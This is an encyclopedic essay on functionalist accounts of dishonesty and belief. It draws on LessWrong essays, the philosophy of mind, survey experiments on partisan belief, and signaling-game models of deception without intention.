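# Functionalist accounts of dishonesty and belief: judging agents by how they respond to evidence

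## What does it mean to judge honesty by response to evidence?

Functionalist accounts of dishonesty are based on how an agent's beliefs and statements respond to evidence. The agent may be a person, an organisation, an animal or a computer program. Under the functional criterion, it is dishonest when a goal other than accuracy explains the pattern of what it believes or tells others, even if it is unaware of that goal. The agent's own report of its beliefs and motives is evidence too, but other evidence can outweigh it. The criterion draws on the philosophy of mind and evolutionary biology, and much of its modern form comes from essays by members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning.

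Suppose a speaker says that 57 is prime, a listener points out that it is 3 times 19, and the speaker says "oops" and drops the claim. *On Lies and Liars*, an essay on honesty norms, describes a speaker whose false claims were convenient, a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and gave an assurance each time that the new date was certain. If the colleague meant it every time, both speakers sincerely said something false. They are equally honest if honesty only means saying what one believes, yet few people would trust the colleague's sixth deadline as much as the other speaker's next remark about primes.

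### The three marks

Unlike the mistake of the speaker who slipped on 57, the colleague's errors show a pattern: they lean towards the colleague's own interest, resist correction, and change with incentives.

The easiest feature to see is that the errors lean in one direction. All five dates were too early, and an early date pleases whoever is waiting for the work. Ordinary mistakes have no such pattern, so knowing what people want doesn't help predict which sums they will get wrong. *On Lies and Liars* finds the same lean in groups. A newcomer to an ideological group raises reasonable worries, hears answers that the group has refined on earlier newcomers, and is convinced. The newcomer is honest throughout, but an outsider who knows only what would suit the group can predict what the newcomer will conclude.

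Errors in one direction are not enough to show dishonesty, because people who simply judge time badly also err in one direction. Resistance to correction helps distinguish the two. After missing four deadlines, someone who was merely bad at judging time should add a week to the next estimate, or at least sound less certain, but the colleague did neither.

People also resist correction when they know more than the person correcting them, so resistance can mislead an observer. In *Partial summary of debate with Benquo and Jessicata*, a record of a 2019 argument among LessWrong members about deception, one side argues that someone who has spent years on one corner of a subject may hold a view that looks bizarre from outside, and may overrate it, without being more self-interested than anyone else. Observers should therefore, this side argues, be slow to attribute strange opinions to self-interest.

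The same record contains an example of the third mark. One participant suggests that when large sums are at stake, people protect their reputations, and the beliefs tied to them, at the expense of the truth, in a way that members of a philosophy club would not. This is an observation about the participants' own community, without data behind it, but it makes the right comparison, between similar people considering similar questions with different stakes. However, paying people to be accurate also makes honest errors rarer, so the change that suggests dishonesty is a shift in belief toward whatever conclusion benefits the person while the evidence stays the same.

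An *honest error* is a false belief or statement that serves none of the agent's goals and that the agent drops when corrected. *Motivated reasoning* is reasoning whose conclusion depends partly on what the reasoner wants to be true, or wants to be seen to believe. *On Intentionality* gives the example of a buyer who likes a shiny trunk in a shop, cannot quite accept shininess as a reason for choosing it, and so thinks up other reasons why it is the best one.

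Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, quotes the philosopher Don Fallis's standard definition of lying in the narrow sense, on which a speaker says something to a hearer, believes it to be false, and intends the hearer to believe it because they heard it. The colleague believed in the deadlines and so did not lie in this sense. *On Lies and Liars* calls the fifth deadline a lie anyway, but grants that this usage is non-standard. The disagreement is about the word "lie", and the functional criterion does not depend on it. The criterion alone also does not determine how wrong the colleague's conduct was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) likewise separates the question of what deception is from the question of when it is wrong.

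### What fixes the conclusion

Here, an observation is *evidence* for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent is evidence-responsive if its credences change when it receives relevant evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, used these ideas in a parable that later writers return to. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, one of which holds a diamond. The boxes carry imperfect signs of their contents. A blue stamp, for instance, is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out those that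 favour A. A curious person instead lists all the signs on both boxes, works through them, and then writes at the bottom that box B has an 85 per cent probability of containing the diamond.

Both sheets end by favouring box B. If the signs had been different, the curious person would have written another number, but the arguer would have written the same sentence, because the auction had settled it. Yudkowsky concludes that the arguer's sentence is evidence only of who paid more. He then applies the parable to private thought. A driver hears the brakes squeal, does not want to pay for new ones, and looks for reasons to think the car is fine. The driver is in effect following the rule "never repair anything expensive", and the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is, not on the reasons found afterwards.

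*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that making a convincing case is hard, and harder for false claims than for true ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an arguer could make a convincing case for 90 of every 100 boxes that hold a diamond and 60 of every 100 that do not. A convincing case is then 1.5 times as probable if the diamond is there, so a listener who started at a credence of 0.5 should move to 0.6. If the listener instead heard the curious person's answer and trusted that person's method, they should move to 0.85. The reply seems right, but it doesn't refute the parable, because the arguments on the sheet may carry some information while the conclusion written beneath them adds none.

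Under the functional criterion, showing that a motive fixed someone's conclusion removes the reason to take their word for it, but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The clever arguer's client may still own the diamond. This is easy to forget in a dispute, and *The Bottom Line* ends with a warning against using the parable to dismiss opponents, since people can say "my opponent is only a clever arguer" to avoid changing their minds.

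The parable also makes the contrast sharper than it usually is. A reader's comment beneath the essay describes a reasoner who pencils in an answer of 65, sees evidence that supports 45, and settles on 55. The final answer reflects both the evidence and the wish. Most real cases are probably like this, so dishonesty under the functional criterion is a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the pattern the other goal explains.

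### From private belief to public speech

Yudkowsky meant his essay mainly as advice about one's own thinking. Ben Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) applied a similar idea to what organisations tell the public, in reply to Nate Soares's plea that people presume good intentions. Hoffman, who appears as "Benquo" in the 2019 debate, imagines a company that rigorously tests its marketing on customers. It keeps whichever version attracts the most customers and never investigates why that version works. Hoffman argues that even if nobody there ever decided to mislead anyone, the company's strategy is to tell whichever lie is most convenient. Nothing in the process forces its claims to be true, and most possible claims are false, so the company ends up making false ones.

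The last step is not justified, because copywriters do not choose slogans at random from all possible claims, and a false claim may sell badly where customers can easily check it. The example does establish a weaker but still useful conclusion: if the slogan is true, the testing is not the reason, except where false claims happen to sell badly.

Hoffman also concludes from this that crediting a speaker with an honest intent to inform is a positive claim about that speaker, which needs support like any other. When he criticised several charities for misleading publicity, people in them replied with personal assurances that they had never held a secret meeting to plan lies. He thought this was irrelevant, because anyone could read the publicity, and if it kept distorting things in ways that were rewarded, an observer could infer that the organisation was responding to the reward.

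Readers objected to the vocabulary. Alexander Gordon-Brown replied that bad intent is a feeling by definition, and that people need a term for deliberate deceit, such as that of an insurance salesman who knowingly sells a useless policy. Hoffman partly conceded the point, saying he regretted having accepted a single scale from good faith to bad. He had already changed "behavior" in his title to "disposition". That change matters for the criterion because a disposition includes what an agent would do under correction or other incentives, and a single act shows little of that. Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, later coined "algorithmic intent" for an aim of this kind, which leaves "intent" available for deliberate deceit like the salesman's.

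Together, the two essays cover two things we can judge about an agent, how it forms its beliefs and how it informs others. An agent can fail at one without failing at the other. The driver with the squealing brakes reasons badly but need not mislead anyone else, while a swindler may have well-founded beliefs and share none of them. The colleague with the deadlines faithfully tells others a belief that was already distorted. The marketing company may have no belief about its slogan at all.

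A rival definition shows why it helps to keep both objects in view. *A Criterion for Deception* also does without intention and defines deception as "misinformation on expectation". Say that Alice makes a statement *s* to Bob, and write *q*(ω) for the probability that Bob gives to the true state of the world, ω. Bob's surprise on learning the truth is −ln *q*(ω), which grows as that probability shrinks. Alice deceives Bob if

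E[−ln *q*(ω | *s*)] > E[−ln *q*(ω)],

where E is the average by Alice's own lights, over what she thinks the truth may be and what she thinks Bob believes. In words, she expects her statement to leave Bob more surprised by the truth as she understands it. The formula catches a speaker who misleads with nothing but true sentences, which the narrow definition of a lie does not. But it measures everything against Alice's own picture of the world, so a speaker who passes on a falsehood they believe does not deceive. The colleague comes out clean. Under the functional criterion there is a further thing to examine, namely how the colleague came to believe in the deadline.

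When the criterion is applied to how an agent informs others, it also needs some link to the agent's goals. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay that models deception with signals and rewards, explains why a misleading signal is deceptive only if the sender benefits from it. Without that condition, the definition would count every accidentally misleading signal as deception, including the remark about 57.

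### Two meanings of "functional"

The name of the criterion hides an ambiguity. Philosophers of mind and biologists both speak of functions, and they usually mean different things.

In the philosophy of mind, a state's function is its causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), the kind of mental state something is depends on how it relates to stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, not on what it is made of. On a deliberately simple version of this view, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a wish to be rid of it and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A creature made of silicon would be in pain if it had a state that did all this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) draws a comparison with mousetraps, since one might say that anything that traps or kills mice is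 a mousetrap. Belief is also defined by its causal role, but no single act reveals it, because what people do also depends on what they want. Of two people who are equally sure it will rain, one who wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, while one who likes singing in the rain will leave it at home.

In biology, a function is more often what a trait is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, because it is not why people have them. Later accounts tie the "because" to natural selection, which gives the notion of a selected-effect function. *Rethinking Biological Functions* illustrates it with the heart, which pumps blood and also generates pressure waves. Hearts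 exist today because ancestral hearts pumped well, not because they generated pressure waves, so only the pumping is a function. Some biologists and philosophers, however, follow Robert Cummins and call any contribution to a larger system's capacities a function, regardless of its history.

Hoffman's slogan fits Wright's analysis. It is on the poster because it sells, and having it there leads to sales. It was selected through customer testing, and it has the function of selling even if no one at the company ever thought about whether it was true.

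The functional criterion needs both meanings of "function". Whether the colleague really believes in the Friday deadline is a question about causal role, which one could test by checking whether they turn down other work for the week or book a train for Saturday. Why such beliefs keep coming back is a question about selected effects, and perhaps they recur because each new date wins a few days of goodwill. The two answers are independent, since a state can do everything that a belief does and still persist because of the approval it brings.

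The causal-role sense of "function" is needed to work out what someone believes when their report does not settle it. The selected-effect sense helps explain how an agent can deceive without intending to, and how a motivated error differs from an honest one. People who believe their own falsehoods raise both issues. So do AI systems, since it is open to dispute whether a program has beliefs at all and, separately, what its training selected its statements for.

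## If reports do not settle what someone believes, what does?

Suppose the colleague who missed five deadlines now promises the work by Friday and says the date is certain. A friend then offers them a cheap, non-refundable train ticket for Saturday, and the colleague turns it down in case they are still working. The promise suggests that they believe they will finish by Friday, but turning down the ticket suggests that they doubt it. We need some way to tell what the colleague believes before we can work out what goal shaped that belief.

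### Words, conduct and the map

Many philosophers start from Frank Ramsey's metaphor of beliefs as maps by which we steer. Neil Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, draws two requirements from it. A belief must change in response to evidence, and it must guide what someone does whenever it is relevant and they notice that it is. Anyone can fall short of either requirement when tired or inattentive. The puzzling cases, which Levy calls recalcitrant, arise when someone keeps professing a belief for a long time while ignoring good evidence against it or acting as if it were false.

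Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, takes the standard view of belief from the philosopher Brian Loar, who listed four typical links between a belief and the rest of a person's life. People tend to believe what plainly follows from their other beliefs and what they see in good conditions. They tend to do what they believe will get them what they want and, when conditions favour sincerity, to assert what they believe. A report is therefore one of several symptoms of belief, listed in no order of importance.

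Conduct is not decisive either. Say the ticket costs £30 and the trip is worth £40 to the colleague. Buying it gains them £10 if they are free on Saturday and loses them £30 if they are not, so with a credence *p* in finishing by Friday, their expected gain is

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. By refusing the ticket, the colleague has shown a credence below 0.75, if money is all they care about here. They may still think Friday more likely than not. What they can't consistently do is call it certain.

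Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when the symptoms conflict. Eric Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, opposes the view that sincerely endorsing a statement is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. His example is "the working poor deserve as much respect as the handsomely paid". Someone who endorses this but does not treat people accordingly doesn't fully believe it, because one must also "walk the walk". In earlier work, as Levy summarises it, he treated a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act and feel in certain ways, which usually but not always occur together. A person who has only some of them is in between believing and not believing. On this account, there may be no hidden fact about what the colleague really thinks about Friday, beyond their being disposed to assert the date but not to plan around it.

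Jenson objects that this explains too little. He imagines Sarah, a professor who has argued in print that races are not biologically real and has campaigned for civil rights. As an admissions officer, however, she turns down a disproportionate number of applicants with names such as DeShawn and LaTonya. If we say only that Sarah "sort of" believes in racial equality, we cannot predict when she will be biased or suggest how she might stop. That is true of the label, but the account also lets us list Sarah's dispositions in detail, such as being fair in seminars and biased when reading files late in the day, and we can use that list to predict her behavior.

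Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a method of predicting behavior. An observer treats a person, an animal or a chess program as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Jenson quotes Dennett as saying that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the other person lacked some information or wanted something different, and only later question the person's rationality. An experiment by Korman and Malle, which Jenson also cites, fits this description. They gave participants odd sentences, such as one about an accountant who put his books in order because he wanted the ice cream truck to pass on the street, and asked them to add whatever would make the sentences make sense. One participant wrote that the accountant wanted to know how much money he had left for ice cream.

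An observer who takes this stance towards the colleague will probably infer that they refused the Saturday ticket because they expect to be working that day, and that they must have made the promise for some other reason, such as to please the person waiting for the work. Presuming that people are rational thus leads the observer to credit the colleague's reasoning but doubt their honesty. Under Schwitzgebel's account, the same evidence shows a divided person, who may not be hiding anything.

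### Why a belief must be able to change

A belief that works like Ramsey's map has to change as the world does, but people hold on to some beliefs against the evidence. If a belief always had to follow the evidence, there could be no motivated beliefs, and we could apply the functional criterion only to statements. Two philosophers have tried to say how much a belief must respond to evidence.

Grace Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that people must be able to revise a mental state in response to evidence for it to count as a belief. Many theorists make the stronger claim that believers are strongly inclined to follow the evidence. Helton doubts this, because psychologists have found that people tend to keep the beliefs they have, and may even accept by default whatever they think about. Her argument for the weaker requirement has two premises.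 First, if someone believes a claim and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality obliges them to revise the belief, though some other duty may outweigh this one. Second, if rationality obliges someone to revise a mental state, they can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. It follows that anyone who believes a claim can revise it in the face of such evidence, whether by dropping it, suspending it or holding it less strongly. If they can't, the state is something else, perhaps a supposition or a pretence.

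The ability need not be voluntary. People recognise a friend's voice without deciding to, and Helton thinks revising a belief may be like that.

The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Helton supports it with cases. Someone who can't read Mandarin is not irrational for failing to correct a belief in light of a Mandarin text, while a fluent reader might be. One could reply that the fluent reader simply has more evidence, so Helton adds the case of someone halfway through a long proof. This person has all the evidence needed to reach the conclusion but is working at the limit of what their mind can process, and so is not irrational for failing to reach it.

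A false belief that prevents someone from correcting a mistake is different from a missing skill. Someone who thinks that 8 × 6 is 46 will divide a restaurant bill wrongly and may be unable to correct the division while they think so, but Helton holds that they still ought to correct it. If this is right, the same should hold for wishes and fears, which are also mental states rather than skills. The colleague's wish to please may stop them from revising the date without taking away their ability, in the relevant sense, to do so.

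A critic could apply the same form of argument to how beliefs are formed. People ought to form beliefs on good evidence, "ought" implies "can", and so anything that people cannot form on good evidence is not a belief. If humans accept by default whatever they think about, this argument would show that they have almost no beliefs. Helton agrees that the conclusion is absurd and denies that there is any such duty about forming beliefs. Helton keeps the duty to revise beliefs because people are able to revise them. In one study, participants moderated their views when the researchers encouraged them to consider contrary evidence. The reply is consistent, but it means that psychologists could in principle discover that there is no duty to revise.

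Carolina Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a similar requirement but denies that every believer has a duty to revise, since animals have beliefs and it makes no sense to hold a bee to obligations. Flores starts from what people use the concept of belief for. If I tell you that Sam believes the shop is shut, I tell you, among other things, that you could change Sam's mind by giving evidence and would not need bullying or emotional appeals. A concept with that use should pick out attitudes that evidence can change.

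Flores holds that belief requires a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, though other factors can *mask* that capacity. Distraction, social pressure or the desire to keep a belief can stop someone from revising it even though they still have the capacity, just as a strong swimmer may sink in a heavy coat without losing the ability to swim. Requiring that anyone be able to change the attitude in any setting would exclude most political opinions. But if a single freak case of revision were enough, calling something a belief would tell us almost nothing.

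Even simple animals can meet this condition. Bees update their picture of where food is when another bee's dance gives them new information. Caterpillars, by contrast, find leaves by moving towards the light, and if an experimenter puts a lamp at the bottom of the tree, they climb down and starve.

Flores also derives a test. If someone receives relevant evidence in good conditions, with no masks at work, and their attitude still does not change, that attitude is not a belief. For example, a teacher marking essays at home can go on imagining a tropical holiday while seeing that there is no beach. The teacher's reasoning is sound, because imagining is not supposed to follow the evidence.

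A defender can invent another mask whenever an attitude fails to change, so the test is informative only if observers can identify the mask independently and remove it. For example, someone who will not be disappointed by a late date could ask the colleague for an estimate in private. If the estimate moves to the following Wednesday, the colleague had the capacity, and the wish to please was masking it.

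### Delusion, faith and the immune system

Clinical delusions are the hardest case that Flores considers. Flores argues that patients usually retain the capacity to respond to evidence, even when they keep a delusion for years against overwhelming evidence. They work hard to avoid counter-evidence, which would be pointless if it could not affect them. In successful cognitive behavioural therapy, they examine the evidence and give the delusion up. The capacity can be masked in some patients by persistent strange experiences that seem to confirm the delusion, and in others by the prospect of a painful discovery that something has gone badly wrong with them.

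The therapy is better evidence than the avoidance, since a patient might avoid a topic only because it is upsetting. However, recoveries are evidence mainly about the patients who recover. Patients who never respond may have a more strongly masked capacity to respond to evidence, or no such capacity, and they could behave the same way in either case. Flores accepts that observers will often find it hard to tell which is true, but thinks there is a fact of the matter.

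Religious conviction raises another possibility, that the word "belief" covers two kinds of state. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes *factual beliefs*, which respond to evidence and guide behaviour wherever they are relevant, from *religious credences*, which signal allegiance to a group and provide a moral outlook. ("Credence" in his sense has nothing to do with probabilities.) According to Levy's description of the theory in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, religious credences are insensitive to evidence and confined to certain settings. Van Leeuwen's supporters point to the Sunday effect, in which religious people behave as their religion requires mainly when something has reminded them of it. If a credence is for showing loyalty, it should not respond to evidence, because an attitude that any good argument could dislodge would be a poor sign of loyalty.

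Joseph Sommer, a psychologist to whom Levy is replying, thinks there is only one kind of belief. Evidence about religion and politics is scattered, and each person has only a little of it, so someone who hears a strong argument against their view can reasonably suppose that the experts they trust have an answer. Levy agrees that there is only one kind but emphasizes trust. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Everyone has all the relevant information, yet when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote that switching wins two times in three, she received more than 10,000 letters deriding her, some from people with doctorates in mathematics. She was right, and her critics would have done better to defer to her. People who defer to experts should not be moved by the next clever argument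 they hear, so they may look immune to evidence when they are relying on what they take to be better evidence.

People sometimes fail to act on a belief because they understand it poorly. Many people believe in evolution but know little more than that all life has a common ancestor, so they reason about particular organisms in ways that conflict with the theory. Levy compares such beliefs to a pirate's treasure map whose only direction is "30 paces from the big palm tree", which is still a map, though a bad one.

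These explanations matter for the functional criterion because they describe people who resist correction, or fail to act on what they say, even though their only goal is accuracy. But they do not cover everyone. Trust in an authority explains why a believer ignores an outsider's argument, but not why the believer chose that authority or would keep trusting it after discovering that it was unreliable. After that discovery, a person who defers in order to be right should change their mind even if their friends do not, while a person who holds the belief out of loyalty will wait for their friends to change theirs.

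According to Levy, Eric Mandelbaum and his colleagues argue that people form beliefs effortlessly and indiscriminately and store them in fragments that may contradict one another. On their account, rejecting a belief takes effort, and people tend not to make that effort when giving up the belief would threaten their sense of being good and rational. Mandelbaum calls this protective mechanism a *psychological immune system*. It would explain why people sometimes become more confident in a belief after seeing evidence against it.

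This challenges Flores because protecting the believer would be the mechanism's normal function, so the resistance would not be just interference. Flores replies with a three-layer model: an underlying capacity to respond to evidence, motives and emotions that can mask it, and social surroundings that can strengthen the masking. On this model, the findings on defensive belief describe the second and third layers. The two accounts differ in practice only where a belief resists evidence even when no one's self-image is threatened any longer, and findings that people sometimes harden their views do not show that this happens. Helton's requirement is also compatible with much of Mandelbaum's account, since it demands only that people can revise their beliefs, however carelessly they formed them.

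### Paying people to say what they think

The people discussed so far meant what they said, but many who profess strange political beliefs may not. Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether inflation fell under President Reagan. They may believe different things, or they may be using the survey to show support for their party.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate belief from partisan cheering. In two experiments, they offered small payments for correct answers and for "don't know", so people who gave a wrong answer to support their party gave up the money. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real", and that Americans often recognise how little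 they know.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it helps to pay respondents for answering "don't know". A respondent faces a question with five possible answers and has no idea which is right, so they give each a credence of 0.2. One answer flatters their party, and the pleasure of giving it is worth 10 cents to them. With no payment, they give the flattering answer. If a correct answer pays a dollar, they still give it, because its expected value is 20 + 10 = 30 cents and that of any other guess is 20. If the experimenter also pays 33 cents for "don't know", that becomes the best choice. An experimenter who paid only for correct answers would wrongly conclude that this respondent believed the flattering answer.

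The same argument supports asking people to bet. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), a blog post about an early version of the study, argues that a bet costs more to people who do not mean what they say, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. The post calls a bet "a tax on bullshit" and takes the study to show that the respondents didn't believe their partisan answers.

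That conclusion is premature. Levy points out that people who want the money may report what they think the experimenter regards as true, whatever they believe themselves. Payment could also make them think harder and form a new opinion rather than reveal the one they already had. He calls much of the evidence from such payments somewhat equivocal. A smaller gap shows that incentives affected the unpaid answers, the paid answers or both.

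Schaffner and Luks avoided the problem in 2018 by asking a question with an obvious answer. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. The Trump crowd was plainly smaller, but, as Levy reports, 15 per cent of Trump voters picked it. No comparable share of Clinton voters or independents did, and Levy and a co-author later replicated the finding. The result is very hard to explain except as a show of support for Trump. It also suggests a limit to such shows of support, since 85 per cent of Trump voters did not pick that photograph even though the size of the crowd was a public controversy at the time.

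Some survey respondents are joking. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2020 that 4 per cent of Americans reported taking bleach against COVID-19. Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with sincerity checks, such as asking people whether they had ever died of a heart attack. The figure fell to zero after they excluded people who failed the checks, chose their answer by mistake, or swallowed something by accident.

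Levy and his colleagues used a similar check on conspiracy theories. They invented a story that the Canadian armed forces were breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. Of the 104 people who endorsed the story, 68 per cent also said that man-made global warming was a hoax, compared with 14 per cent of the 940 who rejected it. About 19 per cent of the whole group therefore called global warming a hoax, and roughly two thirds of them had rejected the raccoon story. Jokers inflated the number but did not account for most of it. For stranger theories, such as the claim that 5G towers spread the coronavirus, almost no sincere believers remained once the jokers were excluded.

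### Mistaking a fantasy for a belief

Some people may sincerely report a belief they do not have. According to the "Pizzagate" theory, senior Democrats were abusing children at a particular restaurant in Washington. Levy calculates that if the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, and thousands of them owned guns. Yet hardly anyone went to rescue the children. Lopez and Hillygus judged that 55 per cent of those who reported believing the theory were probably insincere. That still leaves many people whose inaction needs another explanation.

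Levy suggests that some of these cases involve *shmeliefs*. A shmelief begins in play, when someone enjoys imagining that the world is a certain way. If they become absorbed enough, they forget that they are imagining and mistake the result for a belief. A child who treats a toy giraffe as a patient soon sees evidence that it isn't one, but daily life seldom contradicts a story about secret plotters. Sebastian Dieguez, who has developed the idea at most length, describes people who say the Earth is flat as fans of the view rather than believers in it. Dieguez thinks these fans are unaware that they don't believe it, while Van Leeuwen thinks they usually know at some level.

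The poor evidence that people offer for some claims gives the idea of shmeliefs some support. Some people who said the pandemic was planned pointed out that "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control". Levy doubts that anyone who cites this is even trying to describe the world. But people also cite terrible evidence for things they firmly believe, and Levy himself thinks shmeliefs are rarer than other supporters of the idea suggest. Many apparent cases are insincere answers, many others are real beliefs with vague content, and still others are opinions that respondents make up on the spot. For example, someone who is asked whether Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia, and has never heard the claim, may just consider whether it sounds like something she would do.

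Jenson argues that, for scientific purposes, no single state lies behind both what people report and how they act. When physicists doubted that molecules existed, Jean Perrin compared thirteen independent ways of finding the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, and all of them gave practically the same figure. Methods of detecting beliefs do not agree in this way. In one experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings mostly took the pair on the far right, then praised its colour or texture. People who knew that a sweater had been washed still refused to put it on after hearing that it had belonged to Hitler. In tests of how quickly people sort words and images of White and Black faces, they showed a strong average preference for White people (a standardised difference of 0.80), but the preference was much weaker when they described it themselves (0.31).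 Jenson concludes that cognitive scientists should give up "belief" and study several more specific states, just as botanists have no scientific category for trees. He does not object to the word in everyday life.

Some of his examples are stronger than others. The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair, but choosing the one on the right hardly shows that they believed all the pairs were the same. Disgust could explain the refusal to wear the sweater. A quick reaction to a face may reflect an association that the person doesn't accept. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such habitual responses *aliefs* and reserves "belief" for states that respond to reasons. Jenson answers that the states she calls beliefs can resist evidence too. In one study, experimenters asked people to pick out real suicide notes from fakes and randomly told them they had got 24 or 10 out of 25 right.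 Even after learning that the scores were invented, those with the high score thought they were better than others at the task. This counts against the claim that beliefs always follow the evidence, but Helton and Flores require only the capacity to respond to it.

The argument also has a gap concerning incentives. Jenson counts a disagreement between methods as evidence against a thing's existence only if nobody can explain the disagreement. When a partisan gives one answer when unpaid and another when paid, the partisan's motive may explain the difference, and such a motive would be a poor reason to conclude that the partisan had no belief to hide.

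### Bad belief or false report?

Suppose that no evidence, however strong and in whatever conditions, could change the state behind someone's claim that an election was stolen. Under the requirement that Helton and Flores defend, that state is not a belief, so the person's fault is not believing badly but telling other people, and perhaps themselves, something false about their own mind. This is awkward, because the more completely a wish stops someone from responding to evidence, the weaker the case for accusing them of a dishonest belief. If Helton's second premise is correct, a person who truly could not revise would not even be failing in a duty to do so.

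The functional criterion applies even if the person doesn't believe what they say, because it covers statements as well as beliefs. If group loyalty explains why they keep saying that the election was stolen, the pattern of statements is dishonest whether or not we call the state behind it a belief. We can accuse a believer of handling evidence badly, but someone without the belief has misrepresented what they think, and more evidence about the election would be irrelevant to that complaint.

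The theories give different accounts of the colleague's promise. An observer who takes Dennett's stance will tend to see an ordinary insincere promise from someone who expects to be late. For Schwitzgebel, the colleague partly believes in the Friday date, so "certain" is an exaggeration of something partly true. If a private estimate comes out at Wednesday, Flores can say that the colleague did believe in Friday while influenced by the wish to please. The report was then accurate, and the dishonesty lies in how the colleague maintained the belief. (Whether people who persuade themselves in this way should be called dishonest is a question about self-deception.) If Mandelbaum is right, the colleague may believe both dates in different fragments of the mind, and the remaining question is why the colleague always reports the flattering one.

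If the colleague has a shmelief, they enjoy picturing the finished work and mistake the picture for a forecast. Their real expectation could be quite accurate, as the refused ticket suggests, and only their account of it wrong. Under Jenson's proposal, a scientist would ask what produces the promise and what produces the refusal, and there would be no further question about which one reveals the belief.

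Read literally, the criterion would make everything Van Leeuwen calls religious credence dishonest, because loyalty rather than accuracy explains it. That seems wrong when everyone present understands a creed as a declaration of allegiance, since nobody is misinformed. The charge of dishonesty is more plausible when the same person offers the same words to an outsider as a report of what happened, and relies on the outsider to take them that way.

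Seeing the colleague openly revise their estimate would settle more than any of these theories can from a single promise. *On the value of changing your mind* argues that people who change their minds in response to evidence, when doing so is likely to hurt them, give the best available sign that they care about the truth, because an ulterior motive would have pushed them the other way. If on Tuesday the colleague told the person waiting for the work that Friday was impossible, they would show that their estimate could respond to evidence and that, at least this time, the wish to please had not decided it.

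## How can an agent deceive without intending to?

If the colleague sincerely believed in all five deadlines, most philosophers would say that the colleague deceived nobody. Traditionally, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, which the colleague did not intend to do. Under the functional criterion, the colleague did deceive, so that criterion needs another condition in place of intention.

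Requiring intention in the definition of deception rules out accidents. Suppose a father tells his son that the car keys are on the desk. The father believes this, but the keys are in his coat. His son now has a false belief because of what he said, yet the father has only made a mistake. If we drop intention from the definition and put nothing in its place, the father counts as a deceiver.

Animals seem to deceive, which is one reason to look for a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Subordinate capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when no predator is near, and take food while the dominant monkeys flee. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, describe experiments by Wheeler in which pieces of banana lay on feeding platforms. False alarms made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 per cent of the time, and when they did, the caller got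 more food about 70 per cent of the time. Because it is hard to find out whether a monkey intends another monkey to believe anything, Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, want a definition that covers the monkeys whether or not they have such intentions.

### Signals and rewards

Biologists and philosophers usually define deception by benefit instead of intention. They often study it with *sender–receiver games*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. What each player gains depends on both the state and the act. Skyrms and Barrett give the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is raining where they plan to meet. Both want him to bring an umbrella only if it is raining, so any two sounds will work as long as she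 always uses one for rain and the other for dry weather, and he learns which is which.

If the sender gained only when the receiver made a mistake, no code linking signals to states could last, because the sender would do better by breaking any link the receiver found. Deception therefore depends on receivers having enough interests in common with some senders to make listening worthwhile, which lets other senders take advantage of them.

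Neither player in a signaling game needs a mind. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, Zack M. Davis treats a reward as anything that makes a behaviour happen more often. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe a model in which each state of the world has an urn of balls, with a different colour for each signal. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball at random from that state's urn and sends the matching signal. The payoff then determines how many balls of that colour are added to the urn or removed from it. Signals with high payoffs become more common, even though nothing in the model has desires or beliefs.

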